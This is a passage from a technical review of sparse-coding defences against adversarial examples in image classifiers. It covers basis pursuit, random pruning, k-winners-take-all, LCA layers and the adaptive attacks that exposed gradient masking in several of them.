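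Papyan and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of stability. They call it trivial that a small change in the input has a bounded effect on a network's output, and find it more interesting that the network approximately recovers the codes that generated the input. The first kind is the one that matters for a classifier under attack, and by that standard basis pursuit is not always better than thresholding. In the earlier example of two atoms about one degree apart, two inputs 0.018 apart had Lasso codes 1.27 apart. Thresholding gives codes only about 0.00025 apart, because both atoms respond almost equally to both inputs. Low coherence rules out such pairs of atoms, but a trained dictionary may contain them.

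### Low coherence and Parseval networks

Romano and colleagues concluded from their theorems that penalising coherence during training should make networks more robust. They cited Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, as evidence. In these networks, training penalises the difference between DDᵀ and the identity matrix in each layer. If the difference is zero, the atoms form a Parseval tight frame, which generalises an orthonormal basis to overcomplete dictionaries. According to Romano and colleagues, the penalty made various models significantly more robust to adversarial examples, and their analysis can explain why.

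Among dictionaries with atoms of equal length, tight frames have the lowest possible average squared overlap between atoms, but their coherence, the largest overlap, can still be as high as 1. For example, two copies of an orthonormal basis, each scaled by 1/√2, satisfy DDᵀ = I even though every atom appears twice.

A more direct explanation is that when DDᵀ = I, Dᵀx has the same ℓ2 length as x. Adding a bias and applying a ReLU never increase the distance between two vectors, so an ℓ2 perturbation cannot grow in such a layer, even if the support changes. The success of Parseval networks is therefore better evidence for limiting how much each layer can amplify a perturbation than for recovering sparse codes.

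### Tests with a one-step attack

Romano and colleagues tested both pursuits with the fast gradient sign method. The attack computes the gradient of the loss once and changes every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

The first experiments used artificial data and a single fully connected layer, because generating signals from the multi-layer model is much harder. The true codes had four non-zero entries between 1 and 2, and every input had a margin of at least 1. With a dictionary of 40 atoms in 100 dimensions, the coherence was very low, and thresholding and basis pursuit performed almost equally well. With 150 atoms in 100 dimensions, basis pursuit was clearly more robust, and the guarantee for thresholding no longer applied.

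The conditions explain the collapse, because thresholding needs a coherence below 1/14 (about 0.071) for these codes, and Welch's bound for 150 atoms in 100 dimensions is 0.058. A dictionary would have to be close to the theoretical optimum to meet this condition. Basis pursuit allows a coherence of up to 0.091, but its guarantee was still weak. The published formula covers perturbations up to a length of 0.033, while the inputs typically have a length of about 3. Both classifiers withstood larger perturbations than their guarantees covered.

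The tests on images compared ordinary networks with unrolled ones:

| Dataset | Layers treated as pursuits | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Three, with 64, 128 and 512 filters | One fully connected layer |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Three, with 32, 64 and 128 filters | Four further layers, three of them convolutional |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but has 100 classes. Layered basis pursuit was consistently more accurate under attack than layered thresholding on all three datasets.

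This result agrees with the theory but does not confirm it. Each network learned its own dictionaries, so the networks differ in their filters as well as their pursuit. Romano and colleagues considered using the same dictionaries in every network, but dictionaries trained for reconstruction would have led to poor classification, and training for classification produces different dictionaries for each pursuit. Real images also do not meet the theorems' assumptions, and nobody can guarantee a margin for them.

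The use of a one-step attack is a more serious limitation, because a single gradient step can miss errors that an iterative attack finds, especially in a network that is far from linear. Unrolling also lengthens the chain of computation, which is a known cause of gradient masking. Without an iterative attack, nobody can check whether the one-step attack outperforms it, which would be a sign of masking. Some or all of the advantage of layered basis pursuit may therefore come from gradients that are less useful to the attacker.

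### One pursuit for all layers

Layered basis pursuit finishes one layer before it starts the next, so a later layer cannot correct an earlier one. Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey (2021), in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, proposed deep pursuit, which computes all the codes together by minimising the sum of the layers' objectives:

½‖x − D₁z₁‖₂² + λ₁‖z₁‖₁ + ½‖z₁ − D₂z₂‖₂² + λ₂‖z₂‖₁ + …, with no negative coefficients.

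The code z₁ appears in two of the error terms, one measuring how well z₁ reconstructs the input and the other how well the second layer's code reconstructs z₁. The algorithm starts with an ordinary forward pass. In each further iteration, it goes through the layers in order, takes a gradient step on both error terms of each code and applies the ReLU. The second error term provides feedback from the layer above.

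The sum is a Lasso-type problem with one large dictionary. For two layers, that dictionary has the blocks D₁ and 0 in its upper row and −I and D₂ in its lower row, and it is used to approximate the input followed by zeros. Skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layer, add further blocks. Cazenavette and colleagues argue that errors no longer accumulate from layer to layer and that robustness depends on the coherence of the large dictionary.

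That coherence can severely restrict deep pursuit. After scaling to unit length, the overlap between a first-layer atom and a second-layer atom is an entry of the second-layer atom divided by √2. If the second-layer atom has four non-zero entries, at least one of them is 0.5 or more in absolute value, so the coherence is at least 0.35. The basis-pursuit theorem then allows only one active atom. Spreading the second-layer atom over many entries lowers the overlap but makes z₁ less sparse. Deep pursuit thus avoids the factor of 15 per layer, but it requires a condition that sparse second-layer atoms can hardly meet.

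Cazenavette and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10, again with the fast gradient sign method. They computed the gradient through all the iterations, so the attack accounted for the feedback, but it still took only one step. Their main comparison used small networks with six convolutional layers and a linear classifier. Every model had a clean accuracy of around 90%, so differences under attack did not come from differences in ordinary performance.

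With skip connections, deep pursuit became more robust than layered basis pursuit after very few iterations. Without them, it needed more iterations to match layered basis pursuit, probably because feedback moves only one layer per iteration. Ordinary feed-forward networks were also generally more robust with skip connections. Some wider networks were exceptions, which Cazenavette and colleagues attributed to a training loss that reached zero too early.

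Two observations complicate the sparse-coding explanation. The networks learned their own step sizes, and the reconstruction error rose during the last few iterations, so the final codes did not solve the Lasso problem that the theory describes. Most of the gain in robustness appeared only after the training error had converged, while the feed-forward network became less robust with further training. Cazenavette and colleagues found that the average overlap in the large dictionary predicted robustness well, while the largest overlap, on which the theorems depend, was a less stable measure.

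### Penalties on groups of atoms

Szeghy and colleagues gave a stability theorem for deep pursuit, whose large dictionary has atoms of different lengths and a different penalty for each layer. The classical theorem does not allow these differences, but theirs does. It also allows a penalty on the Euclidean length of a group of coefficients, which tends to make the atoms in a group active or inactive together.

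Unequal penalties weaken the guarantee. If the largest penalty is twice the smallest, the permitted number of non-zeros, k, falls by a third and the error bound for each coefficient rises from 6ε to 9ε. With groups, one active atom makes every atom in its group count towards k, so a code that uses one atom from each of four groups of four has k = 16.

Szeghy and colleagues tested a single layer against an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, with each step limited to an equal share of ε. This attack is stronger than the one-step version, but it can change a pixel by the full ε only if every step moves that pixel in the same direction. On artificial data, they used 300 atoms in 100 dimensions, divided into 75 groups of four. Eight groups were active, for a total of 32 active atoms, whereas Welch's bound limits the ordinary theorem to four at the setting behind the 6ε bound.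 The researchers say that the experiments lie outside their theory.

Grouped basis pursuit classified all these inputs correctly under small perturbations. Ordinary basis pursuit was inaccurate even without an attack. The comparison favours the grouped method because it was given the true groups.

On MNIST, which has no true groups, neither method was consistently better. The pursuit most robust to white-box attack was a pooled version that passes only the length of each group's coefficient vector to the classifier, 32 numbers instead of 256. Pooling hides some changes in the code from the classifier. For example, if the coefficients of two atoms in one group change from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the length stays the same. This could reduce the harm when similar atoms exchange coefficients, if they are in the same group.

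Szeghy and colleagues also trained feed-forward networks to approximate the pooled codes quickly. One of these, a simplified transformer, had the highest accuracy on MNIST under large perturbations. But they tested it only with perturbations computed on the pooled pursuit, a transfer attack, whereas they tested the pursuits with attacks computed on the pursuits themselves. The transformer's higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that it would resist attacks computed on it directly.

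## Keeping only the largest activations, and how such defences were tested

Deep pursuit needs many passes through a network to decide which units stay active. Computing a layer's outputs once and setting most of them to zero takes less computation. Several groups proposed defences of this kind. Other researchers then attacked two of them, random pruning and k-winners-take-all, with full knowledge of how they worked, and almost none of the reported robustness remained.

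### Random pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed dropping activations at random from a network that has already been trained. For a layer with m outputs, the rule has four steps:

1. Divide the absolute value of each output by the sum of all the absolute values, and treat the results as probabilities.
2. Draw m times from the outputs with these probabilities. The same output can come up more than once.
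3. Set every output that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each surviving output by the probability that it would come up at least once.

With outputs (6, 3, 1), the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Over three draws, the chances of being kept are about 94%, 66% and 27%. If the last output is kept, the rule scales it up from 1 to 3.7, so that its average over many runs stays at 1. In a wide layer, the rule sets at least about 37% of the outputs to zero on average, and more if a few outputs are much larger than the rest.

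Dhillon and colleagues described attack and defence as a zero-sum game in which the defender gains by playing at random. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), gives their practical argument that rescaling keeps the network's behaviour on clean inputs close to the original, while randomness makes the gradients hard for an attacker to compute. This argument concerns the attacker's search and does not imply that the nearest misclassified input is further away. The stability theorems do not apply either, because the support changes between runs on the same input. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), reports only small improvements when the method is combined with adversarial training.

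The first tests used an attack that took a single step along the gradient. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that a gradient computed for one random draw is unreliable, because the next draw prunes different units. They reported that a stronger attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

Those two figures came from a faulty copy of the defence. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020), written jointly by a designer of the defence and one of its attackers, explained the mistake. The original method averages the network's output over many random passes, but the copy used only one. A single pass is noisier, so the copy needed 2m draws per layer to keep clean accuracy at about 83%. Doubling the number of draws lowers the minimum expected share of a layer's outputs that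 the rule removes from about 37% to 14%, so the copy could prune much less.

Dhillon and Carlini then ran the defence as designed, with m draws and 100 passes per image. The 2018 attack no longer worked, and the defence kept its claimed accuracy. Even after more than 10,000 iterations, the attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong class less than half the time.

A transfer attack still did better than a white-box one, which is a sign of gradient masking. Perturbations computed on the undefended network made the defended one output the chosen class 70% of the time. The original paper's remark that random pruning leaves a linear model's average output unchanged helps explain this. Averaging such a model over enough passes would restore the undefended version, including its errors. A deep network is not linear, but its average apparently stays close enough to the undefended network to share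 most of its weaknesses. An attack revised to exploit this reduced accuracy to 0.1% at a perturbation size of 0.031.

The 2018 conclusion about random pruning was therefore correct, although the experiment behind it contained an error. Dhillon and Carlini say that the error was found only because both teams had published their code, and that the need for a different number of draws should have been a warning.

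### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced the ReLU with a deterministic rule that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Since layers differ in width, k is a fixed share of each layer's outputs, usually 10% or 20%. In a convolutional layer, the rule ranks the outputs from all channels and positions together. The rest of the network stays the same, and finding the k largest values takes little extra time.

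Networks in the 1980s already used such competition to identify the largest of a set of numbers, but their units gave only yes-or-no outputs. Xiao and colleagues said they wanted to make adversarial examples hard to find, not to remove them. They did this by making the network's output jump so often that its gradient would be useless.

For example, suppose a layer with three units outputs (1.00, 0.99, 0.20), and the next layer computes a score as their weighted sum, with weights 2, −1 and 0. A positive score means class A. With k = 1, the first layer keeps only its first output, and the score is 2.00. If a slight change to the input moves the outputs to (0.99, 1.00, 0.20), the layer keeps only the second output, the score falls to −1.00, and the label changes. A ReLU layer would keep all three outputs in both cases, and the score would move from 1.01 to 0.98.

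Before the switch, the gradient of the score with respect to the three outputs is (2, 0, 0), which predicts that the change will lower the score from 2.00 to 1.98. An attacker relying on this gradient would expect to reach a score of zero only by lowering the first output by a full unit, but shifting the first two outputs by just over 0.005 each is enough. The gradient is correct as long as the ranking stays the same, but it contains no information about the second output, which is about to become the largest. With the ReLU, the gradient is (2, −1, 0), and it correctly predicts the new score of 0.98.

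The jump is as large as the values of the outputs that swap places. If a layer's outputs were spread evenly around zero and it kept about half of them, the cutoff would be close to zero and a swap would do little harm. (The ReLU always cuts off at zero, so it is continuous.) Keeping only the top 10% puts the cutoff at a much larger value, so a sparser layer has bigger jumps under this rule.

Soft thresholding avoids the jumps by subtracting the threshold from each activation it keeps. If the layer in the example above subtracted its largest discarded output from the one it kept, it would return (0.01, 0, 0) before the change and (0, 0.01, 0) after it, with scores of 0.02 and −0.01. The label still changes, but the score moves by 0.03 instead of 3. The Lasso code behaves similarly, so its shrinkage is useful here, although it is a nuisance in the recovery theorems.

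The selection cannot change as long as every output moves by less than half the gap between the k-th largest and the next. This condition resembles the one on the encoder gap, but in a wide layer the gap is tiny. If a layer has 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions, or 65,536 outputs, and their values follow a normal distribution, neighbouring values near the cut for the top 10% are on average only about 0.00009 standard deviations apart. One swap among thousands of active units has little effect, but a perturbation causes many at once, and each layer passes the altered pattern to the next. Xiao and colleagues describe a radical reorganisation of the later layers.

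They also proved a theorem about a single layer with random weights. If the layer is wide enough, any change to the input beyond a given size, measured at right angles to the input, almost certainly alters the set of active units. The wider the layer, the smaller the change needed. This is close to the opposite of the stability theorems for sparse codes, which give conditions under which the support does not change. k-winners-take-all produces sparse activations but was deliberately designed without this stability.

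Xiao and colleagues had little trouble training such networks, even though training also follows gradients. Networks that kept fewer than 20% of their activations learned slowly, so the team started with a larger share and reduced it in small steps. Their theoretical explanation is that in a sufficiently wide layer, different training inputs activate almost separate sets of units, so the weights for one input can change without disturbing the others. The training loss also adds up many examples, which evens out the jumps from any one of them.

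### First claims and re-evaluation

Xiao and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, against several white-box attacks and one transfer attack, and reported the lowest accuracy across them. On CIFAR-10, with attacks of size 0.031, k-winners-take-all raised this accuracy from 0% to 13.1% without adversarial training and from 43.6% to 50.7% with it. On SVHN, with larger attacks of size 0.047, it raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 42.7% to 56.9%. Accuracy under attack improved with all four training methods they tried, though clean accuracy fell by a few points in most cases.

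Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences accepted at leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Most of these defences had already faced some form of adaptive attack. They chose k-winners-take-all because it masks gradients on purpose, so if it had worked, it would have contradicted the common view that masking is a fundamental flaw. They attacked the released CIFAR-10 models with perturbations of size 8/255, the same as before, and with 10% of activations kept, the setting for which the original paper reported its best results.

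| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Under attack, Xiao and colleagues | Under attack, Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
| Ordinary | k-winners-take-all | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| Adversarial | k-winners-take-all | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

(Tramèr and colleagues cite the last claim as 50.0%.)

The first results were misleading mainly because the attacks relied on gradients that were accurate only for tiny changes to the image. Tramèr and colleagues moved an image in a random direction by up to 0.1% of the input range and plotted the correct class's lead over the other classes. The lead stayed roughly constant, then jumped to a new value and stayed there until the next jump. They also ran the standard gradient attack for 400 steps, whereas the original evaluation had used 20 to 40 without repetitions.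 The attack did not reliably make progress and seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. Their final attack accounted for the jumps and succeeded on nearly every image.

Xiao and colleagues checked whether black-box attacks, which don't use the target's gradients, did more damage than white-box ones, which would be a sign of gradient masking. They found no such pattern, even when they computed the perturbations on an independently trained copy of the network. But their black-box tests were all transfer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues object that these are often weak, because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally. They estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks cannot be used to refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less. Attacks that query the target directly would have been a better check, but the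 original evaluation included none.

They also note that some of the attacks minimised the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, although the evaluation limited its ℓ∞ size. Such attacks should leave accuracy much higher than a proper ℓ∞ attack would. In the published figures the difference was often only a few points, which suggests that the ℓ∞ attacks were performing poorly too.

The last row of the table is the most damaging. An adversarially trained network with ordinary ReLUs kept 43.6% accuracy in the original tests, and replacing the ReLUs left only 0.16%. If a network's own gradients are useless for finding harmful perturbations, adversarial training uses only weak ones, and the network doesn't learn to resist stronger ones. Athalye and colleagues had found the same problem in a defence that encodes each pixel as a row of zeros and ones. Its reported accuracy with adversarial training was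 80%, but it fell to 30% under their attack, less than adversarial training achieved alone.

k-winners-take-all was not the only defence among the thirteen with a connection to sparsity. Another used a sparse Fourier transform, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented it too, along with all the rest. They were careful not to claim that the underlying ideas have no merit. Their complaint was that the evaluations could not support the claims, and they insist that no automatic procedure can replace an attack fitted to the defence.

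### An attacker without access to the weights

A defence that fails against white-box attacks might still be useful if the attacker cannot see the network's weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested nine defences in this setting, including k-winners-take-all. In the main tests, the attacker could query the defended network for labels and had between 1% and 100% of its training data. The attacker used these to train a substitute model for a transfer attack. None of the networks had adversarial training, because the aim was to measure the effect of each defence by itself.

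The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attack that did most damage to the undefended network, a 56-layer ResNet.

| Attacker's share of the training data | Undefended network | With k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% |

When the attacker could not query the defence and trained the substitute on the original labels, the two networks scored almost the same, at 38.4% and 38.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, the network with k-winners-take-all again did slightly worse against the attacker with all the data, scoring 6.3% compared with 11.1%.

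Mahmood and colleagues describe this performance as about equal to the undefended network's or slightly worse. They attribute the deficit on CIFAR-10 to the defended network's clean accuracy, which was about five points lower, and they trace that difference to software. Five points seems too little to explain gaps of 12 to 26 points. Under the weakest attacks, the undefended network scored about 99%, more than its clean accuracy of 93%, which suggests that the test used only images that a network classified correctly before the attack. If so, lower clean accuracy would not directly reduce the score.

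Tramèr and colleagues had suggested, more worryingly, that the jumps might create new errors close to inputs that the undefended network classifies correctly and confidently. The three-unit example shows how this can happen, since the ReLU score hardly moved while the k-winners-take-all score changed sign. The black-box results fit this explanation, but Mahmood and colleagues did not test it.

### A front end that rounds its coefficients

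Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, put the selection before the network instead of inside it. Their front end continues the approach that Marzi and colleagues had tried with wavelets. It computes the inner product of each small image patch with every atom of an overcomplete dictionary learned from clean images. It then keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values and replaces each with its sign, +1 or −1. The classifier receives only this pattern of signs, and its training also uses only clean images.

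The front end is meant to weaken the perturbation before it reaches the classifier, and the rounding can do this very effectively. By the dual-norm argument, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε changes a coefficient by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of its atom. For a colour patch of 4 × 4 pixels, which has 48 values, that norm is at most 6.9, so an attack of size 0.031 changes a coefficient by at most about 0.21. A coefficient of 1 therefore stays above 0.78, and if it remains among the k largest, the front end still rounds it to +1, which removes the change completely.

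The defence is again weakest at the cutoff between kept and dropped coefficients. Suppose the last coefficient kept is 0.50 and the first dropped is 0.49. A tiny perturbation can reverse their order, and the output then loses one full entry and gains another. Rounding makes the jump larger, because a coefficient that barely survives counts as much as the strongest one. These swaps are more likely when many coefficients lie near the cutoff, which can happen when atoms overlap, because overlapping atoms tend to respond similarly to the same patch.

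Rounding also makes the front end hard to test. Small changes in a coefficient usually leave its sign unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an ordinary gradient attack no useful direction. A white-box test is informative only if the attacker replaces that gradient with a useful approximation and also allows for changes in the selection. The front end postdates the study by Tramèr and colleagues and is not among the nine defences that Mahmood and colleagues examined. Given the k-winners-take-all case, designers' own white-box results are weak evidence for a defence of this type. Success against an outside team that had studied both the selection and the rounding would be much stronger evidence.

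### Suppressing channels by class

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) started from the observation that clean and adversarial images activate the channels of a convolutional layer differently. Each channel holds one filter's responses at all positions. A clean image of a given class activates some channels strongly and others weakly. An adversarial image activates the channels more evenly, including ones that matter little for the true class. Adversarial training brought the size of the activations under attack closer to normal but did not fully restore their distribution over the channels.

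Their remedy adds a small linear classifier to a layer and multiplies each channel by that classifier's weight for one class, which weakens channels with little relevance to that class. During training, they use the true class. At test time the true class is unknown, so they use the class that the small classifier predicts. They combine this module with adversarial training.

The module weights channels and does not necessarily set many of them to exactly zero. The weights depend on the small classifier's prediction, so a perturbation that fools this classifier makes the module strengthen the channels of the wrong class. An adaptive test therefore has to attack both the small classifier and the main one, since attacking only the final output may overstate the benefit.

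### Transformers that are already sparse

All these defences assume that an ordinary network is not sparse enough. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) found that trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are very sparse without any rule to make them so. In the fully connected blocks inside each layer, an average of 3.0% of units had a non-zero output after the ReLU for a given input in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in ViT-B16, an image classifier. Larger models were sparser. Networks trained on random labels were also sparse, so the sparsity does not depend on finding meaningful categories in the data.

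Both figures are below the 10% that Xiao and colleagues chose for their most robust setting, yet ordinary vision transformers are still easy to attack. Having few active units is therefore not enough to make a network robust. A bound depends on how easily inactive units switch on and how strongly active ones respond, and counting non-zero outputs doesn't measure either of these.

Li and colleagues also made the activations sparser by keeping only the k largest in each block. The networks became less sensitive to wrong labels in the training data and more robust to corrupted inputs. They were also better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. These gains are useful, but the noise was not tailored to the network, so these results cannot replace an adaptive test.

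### The standard for comparison

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues started in 2020, provides a common measure for such claims. It tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that includes a random search without gradients. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 73.71% accuracy under these attacks on CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. They used adversarial training with a very large network and many training images made by a generative model. They estimated that making everything larger would raise accuracy slowly towards a ceiling of about 90%.

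The leaderboard's entry conditions exclude many defences from this line of research. A model must give the same output each time it sees the same input, have gradients that are not generally zero, and compute its output without an optimisation loop. Random pruning violates the first condition, the rounding front end violates the second, and a classifier that solves a Lasso problem for every input violates the third. The conditions exist because a fixed set of attacks is unreliable for such models. A sparse-coding defence therefore usually needs its own adaptive evaluation before anyone can compare it with these figures.

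One sparsifying method did improve on the 2024 result. *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024) adds a step after the activation functions of networks that have already undergone adversarial training. The step replaces each activation with its average over the training data if the difference between them is small. This removes small deviations, which a perturbation can easily produce. The method raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%.

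Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of that figure, and the sparsifying step for about a point and a half. Even this small gain may be overstated, because the step is flat for small deviations and jumps at its threshold, and these two features made earlier defences look stronger than they were.

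## Sparse-coding layers trained inside deep networks

A rule that keeps a layer's largest outputs ignores similarity between units, so if two atoms are nearly the same and both match the input, both stay active. A pursuit instead subtracts what one atom has explained before it gives weight to another. Several groups have built layers that run such a pursuit inside a trained network, most often with an algorithm that Rozell, Johnson and colleagues introduced in *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits* (2008).

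### Units that inhibit their neighbours

The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) has one unit per atom. Each unit has an internal state uₖ, modelled on the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, and an output zₖ. The output is zero until the state exceeds the threshold λ, and uₖ − λ above it. The state changes at a rate proportional to

dₖᵀx − uₖ − Σ (dₖᵀdₙ)zₙ, where the sum runs over all other units n.

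The first term raises the unit's state according to how well its atom matches the input. The second makes the state decay when nothing sustains it. The third creates competition, as each active unit inhibits the others in proportion to its own output and to the overlap between its atom and theirs.

In the running example, x = (3, 4), λ = 1, and the three atoms d₁, d₂ and d₃ match the input with strengths 3, 4 and 5. The overlaps are 0 between d₁ and d₂, 0.6 between d₁ and d₃, and 0.8 between d₂ and d₃. Suppose each pass changes a state by half of the expression above.

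| | States u | Outputs z |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| After pass 1 | (1.5, 2, 2.5) | (0.5, 1, 1.5) |
| After pass 2 | (1.8, 2.4, 3.2) | (0.8, 1.4, 2.2) |
| Settled | (0.6, 0.8, 5) | (0, 0, 4) |

No unit is active at the start, so in the first pass each state moves halfway to its match. In the second pass, the third unit inhibits the second by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and the first by 0.9, while those two together inhibit it by 1.1. After that, the third unit's activity rises and the others' activity falls until only the third is active. The settled outputs are the Lasso code. If each pass applied the whole change instead of half, the rule would be iterative soft thresholding with L = 1.

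Once the network settles, the state of a silent unit equals the inner product of its atom with the residual. The distance from that state to the threshold, here 0.4 and 0.2, is therefore the slack that defines the encoder gap. This means the stability lemma for Lasso codes applies to an LCA layer that has settled, but not to one that stops after a few passes.

Each ReLU unit computes its output independently of its neighbours, without this competition, which is why the single thresholding pass left all three units active for this input.

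### Attacks computed on other networks

Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018) stacked several such layers in *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning Transferable Examples*. Each layer codes the states of the layer below and sends back feedback that pushes those states towards its reconstruction of them. A linear classifier used the top layer's code to distinguish photographs of the actress Halle Berry from photographs of other people, in a set of 5,763 colour images of 64 × 64 pixels.

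Springer and colleagues tested the sparse model against an attacker with no access to it. They used an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method to compute perturbations on DenseNet121, an ordinary convolutional network, then tried them on the sparse model and four other convolutional networks. All four were much less accurate on the perturbed images than on clean images or images with random noise of the same mean and standard deviation. The sparse model's accuracy hardly changed, though the test set had only 150 images.

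The five convolutional networks had all started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the sparse model had not. Perturbations transfer more easily between similar models, so the attack may have failed on the sparse model because it differed from the others. Springer and colleagues' measurements of how far each model's internal representation moved support this reading. The sparse representation moved by 0.05 under the attack, little more than the 0.04 it moved under random noise. The measurements also weaken the idea that a stable representation prevents misclassification, because one convolutional network, InceptionV3, moved by only 0.08 and the attack still fooled it.

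Kim, Rego and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples*, used the LCA to clean images before passing them to an ordinary classifier. Their front end imitates the early visual system. A model of the retina turns the image into noisy electrical spikes, sums them over 128 milliseconds, and passes the result to layers of competing units. They used projected gradient descent to attack the classifier, a ResNet50, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then applied the front end to the finished adversarial images. The table gives the share of images for which the classifier's top prediction was correct.

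| Processing before the classifier | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 9.5% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 45.9% | 23.5% |
| Retina model | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| Retina model and sparse coding | 48.8% | 35.4% |
| The same with feedback from higher layers | 48.2% | 35.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the retina model, and sparse coding added about five points. Even JPEG compression, which is not designed as a defence, recovered 14 points against this attacker, who did not know the image would be altered. Kim and colleagues conclude that their model's output is inherently immune to adversarial examples, but accuracy was still 13 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. They also say they did not intend the work as a comprehensive defence. An informed attacker could use the identity-function method of Athalye and colleagues and average over many runs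 to handle the random spikes.

### Curved response surfaces

In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) offered a geometric reason why competition might protect a network from an attacker who does follow its gradients. They looked at the set of inputs that produce the same output from one unit. For a ReLU unit, this set is a flat surface at right angles to the unit's weights, so the input can move any distance in those directions without changing the output. For an LCA unit, the surface curves away from the origin, because an input that moves away from the unit's atom activates competitors.

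In the running example, if x moves one unit at right angles to d₃, towards d₂, it becomes (2.2, 4.6). The ReLU unit for d₃ still returns 4, but in the LCA layer the unit for d₂ switches on with an output of 1.11, and the output for d₃ falls to 3.11. To bring it back to 4, the input would have to move another 0.89 along d₃.

A gradient attack moves at right angles to these surfaces. It raises a ReLU unit's output by adding a multiple of the unit's weights to the image, whatever the image is, but to raise an LCA unit's output it first has to bring the image closer to the unit's atom. Paiton and colleagues therefore predicted that perturbations against LCA layers would look more like the attack's target class. This was visible on MNIST digits. When an attack changed the label of a 1 to a 3, the image came to resemble a 3. They could not tell whether the prediction held on CIFAR-10 images.

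The argument concerns the direction of an attack, not its size, as Paiton and colleagues acknowledge. The geometry can even make the output more sensitive to a perturbation of a given size. At the input (2.2, 4.6), a small perturbation in the most effective direction changes the LCA output for d₃ by 1.67 times the perturbation's length, because the competing atoms overlap. The ReLU output changes by at most the perturbation's length. Selectivity is also a form of sensitivity, since a selective unit's output falls quickly when the input departs from its atom. Paiton and colleagues found that the surfaces curved more as they added atoms, but adding atoms in the same space also increases their overlap, which weakens the guarantees of the stability theorems.

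Paiton and colleagues tested whether attacks on networks with sparse-coding layers need larger perturbations. They trained an LCA layer without labels and put a classifier of one or two layers on top. They compared it with ordinary networks that had the same number of trainable weights, similar accuracy and equally well calibrated confidence. They attacked 10,000 test images each from MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. Each attack followed the gradient towards a randomly chosen wrong class, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, until the network gave that class 90% confidence. In all but one of the comparisons between two-layer networks, the average squared size of the perturbation was larger for the network with the LCA layer. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with the deeper classifier.

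An attack without a size limit nearly always succeeds, so a failed attack is unlikely to be mistaken for robustness. But the perturbation it finds gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest one that works. On a curved surface, the gradient keeps changing direction, so an attack that takes small fixed steps can follow an indirect path. Reaching 90% confidence also takes a larger change than crossing the boundary between two classes, and Paiton and colleagues did not measure the distance to that boundary. The networks also learned different features, because the LCA layer was trained to reconstruct images and the ordinary first layer was trained to classify them. Part of the difference in robustness may come from this training rather than from the competition within the LCA layer.

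### A full white-box attack

*LCANets* (2022) provides the most informative test of these layers. It uses ordinary convolutional networks, such as ResNets, whose first layer is a convolutional LCA layer. According to Teti's slides on *LCANets*, earlier attackers had little or no knowledge of the sparse layer. *LCANets* describes its attacks as the first with full knowledge of a sparse-coding layer in a convolutional network.

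The results depend on the type of disturbance:

| Disturbance | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and other corruptions | CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test images with synthetic damage | Significantly more accurate than standard networks |
| Black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's answers | UCF-101, video clips of 101 human actions | Competitive with the other networks |
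| White-box projected gradient descent | UCF-101 | Not robust |

The comparison on UCF-101 included an adversarially trained ResNet50 and a network whose first layer imitates measured properties of the visual cortex. The paper concludes that sparse-coding layers "are not very robust to white-box attacks", contrary to what earlier researchers had thought.

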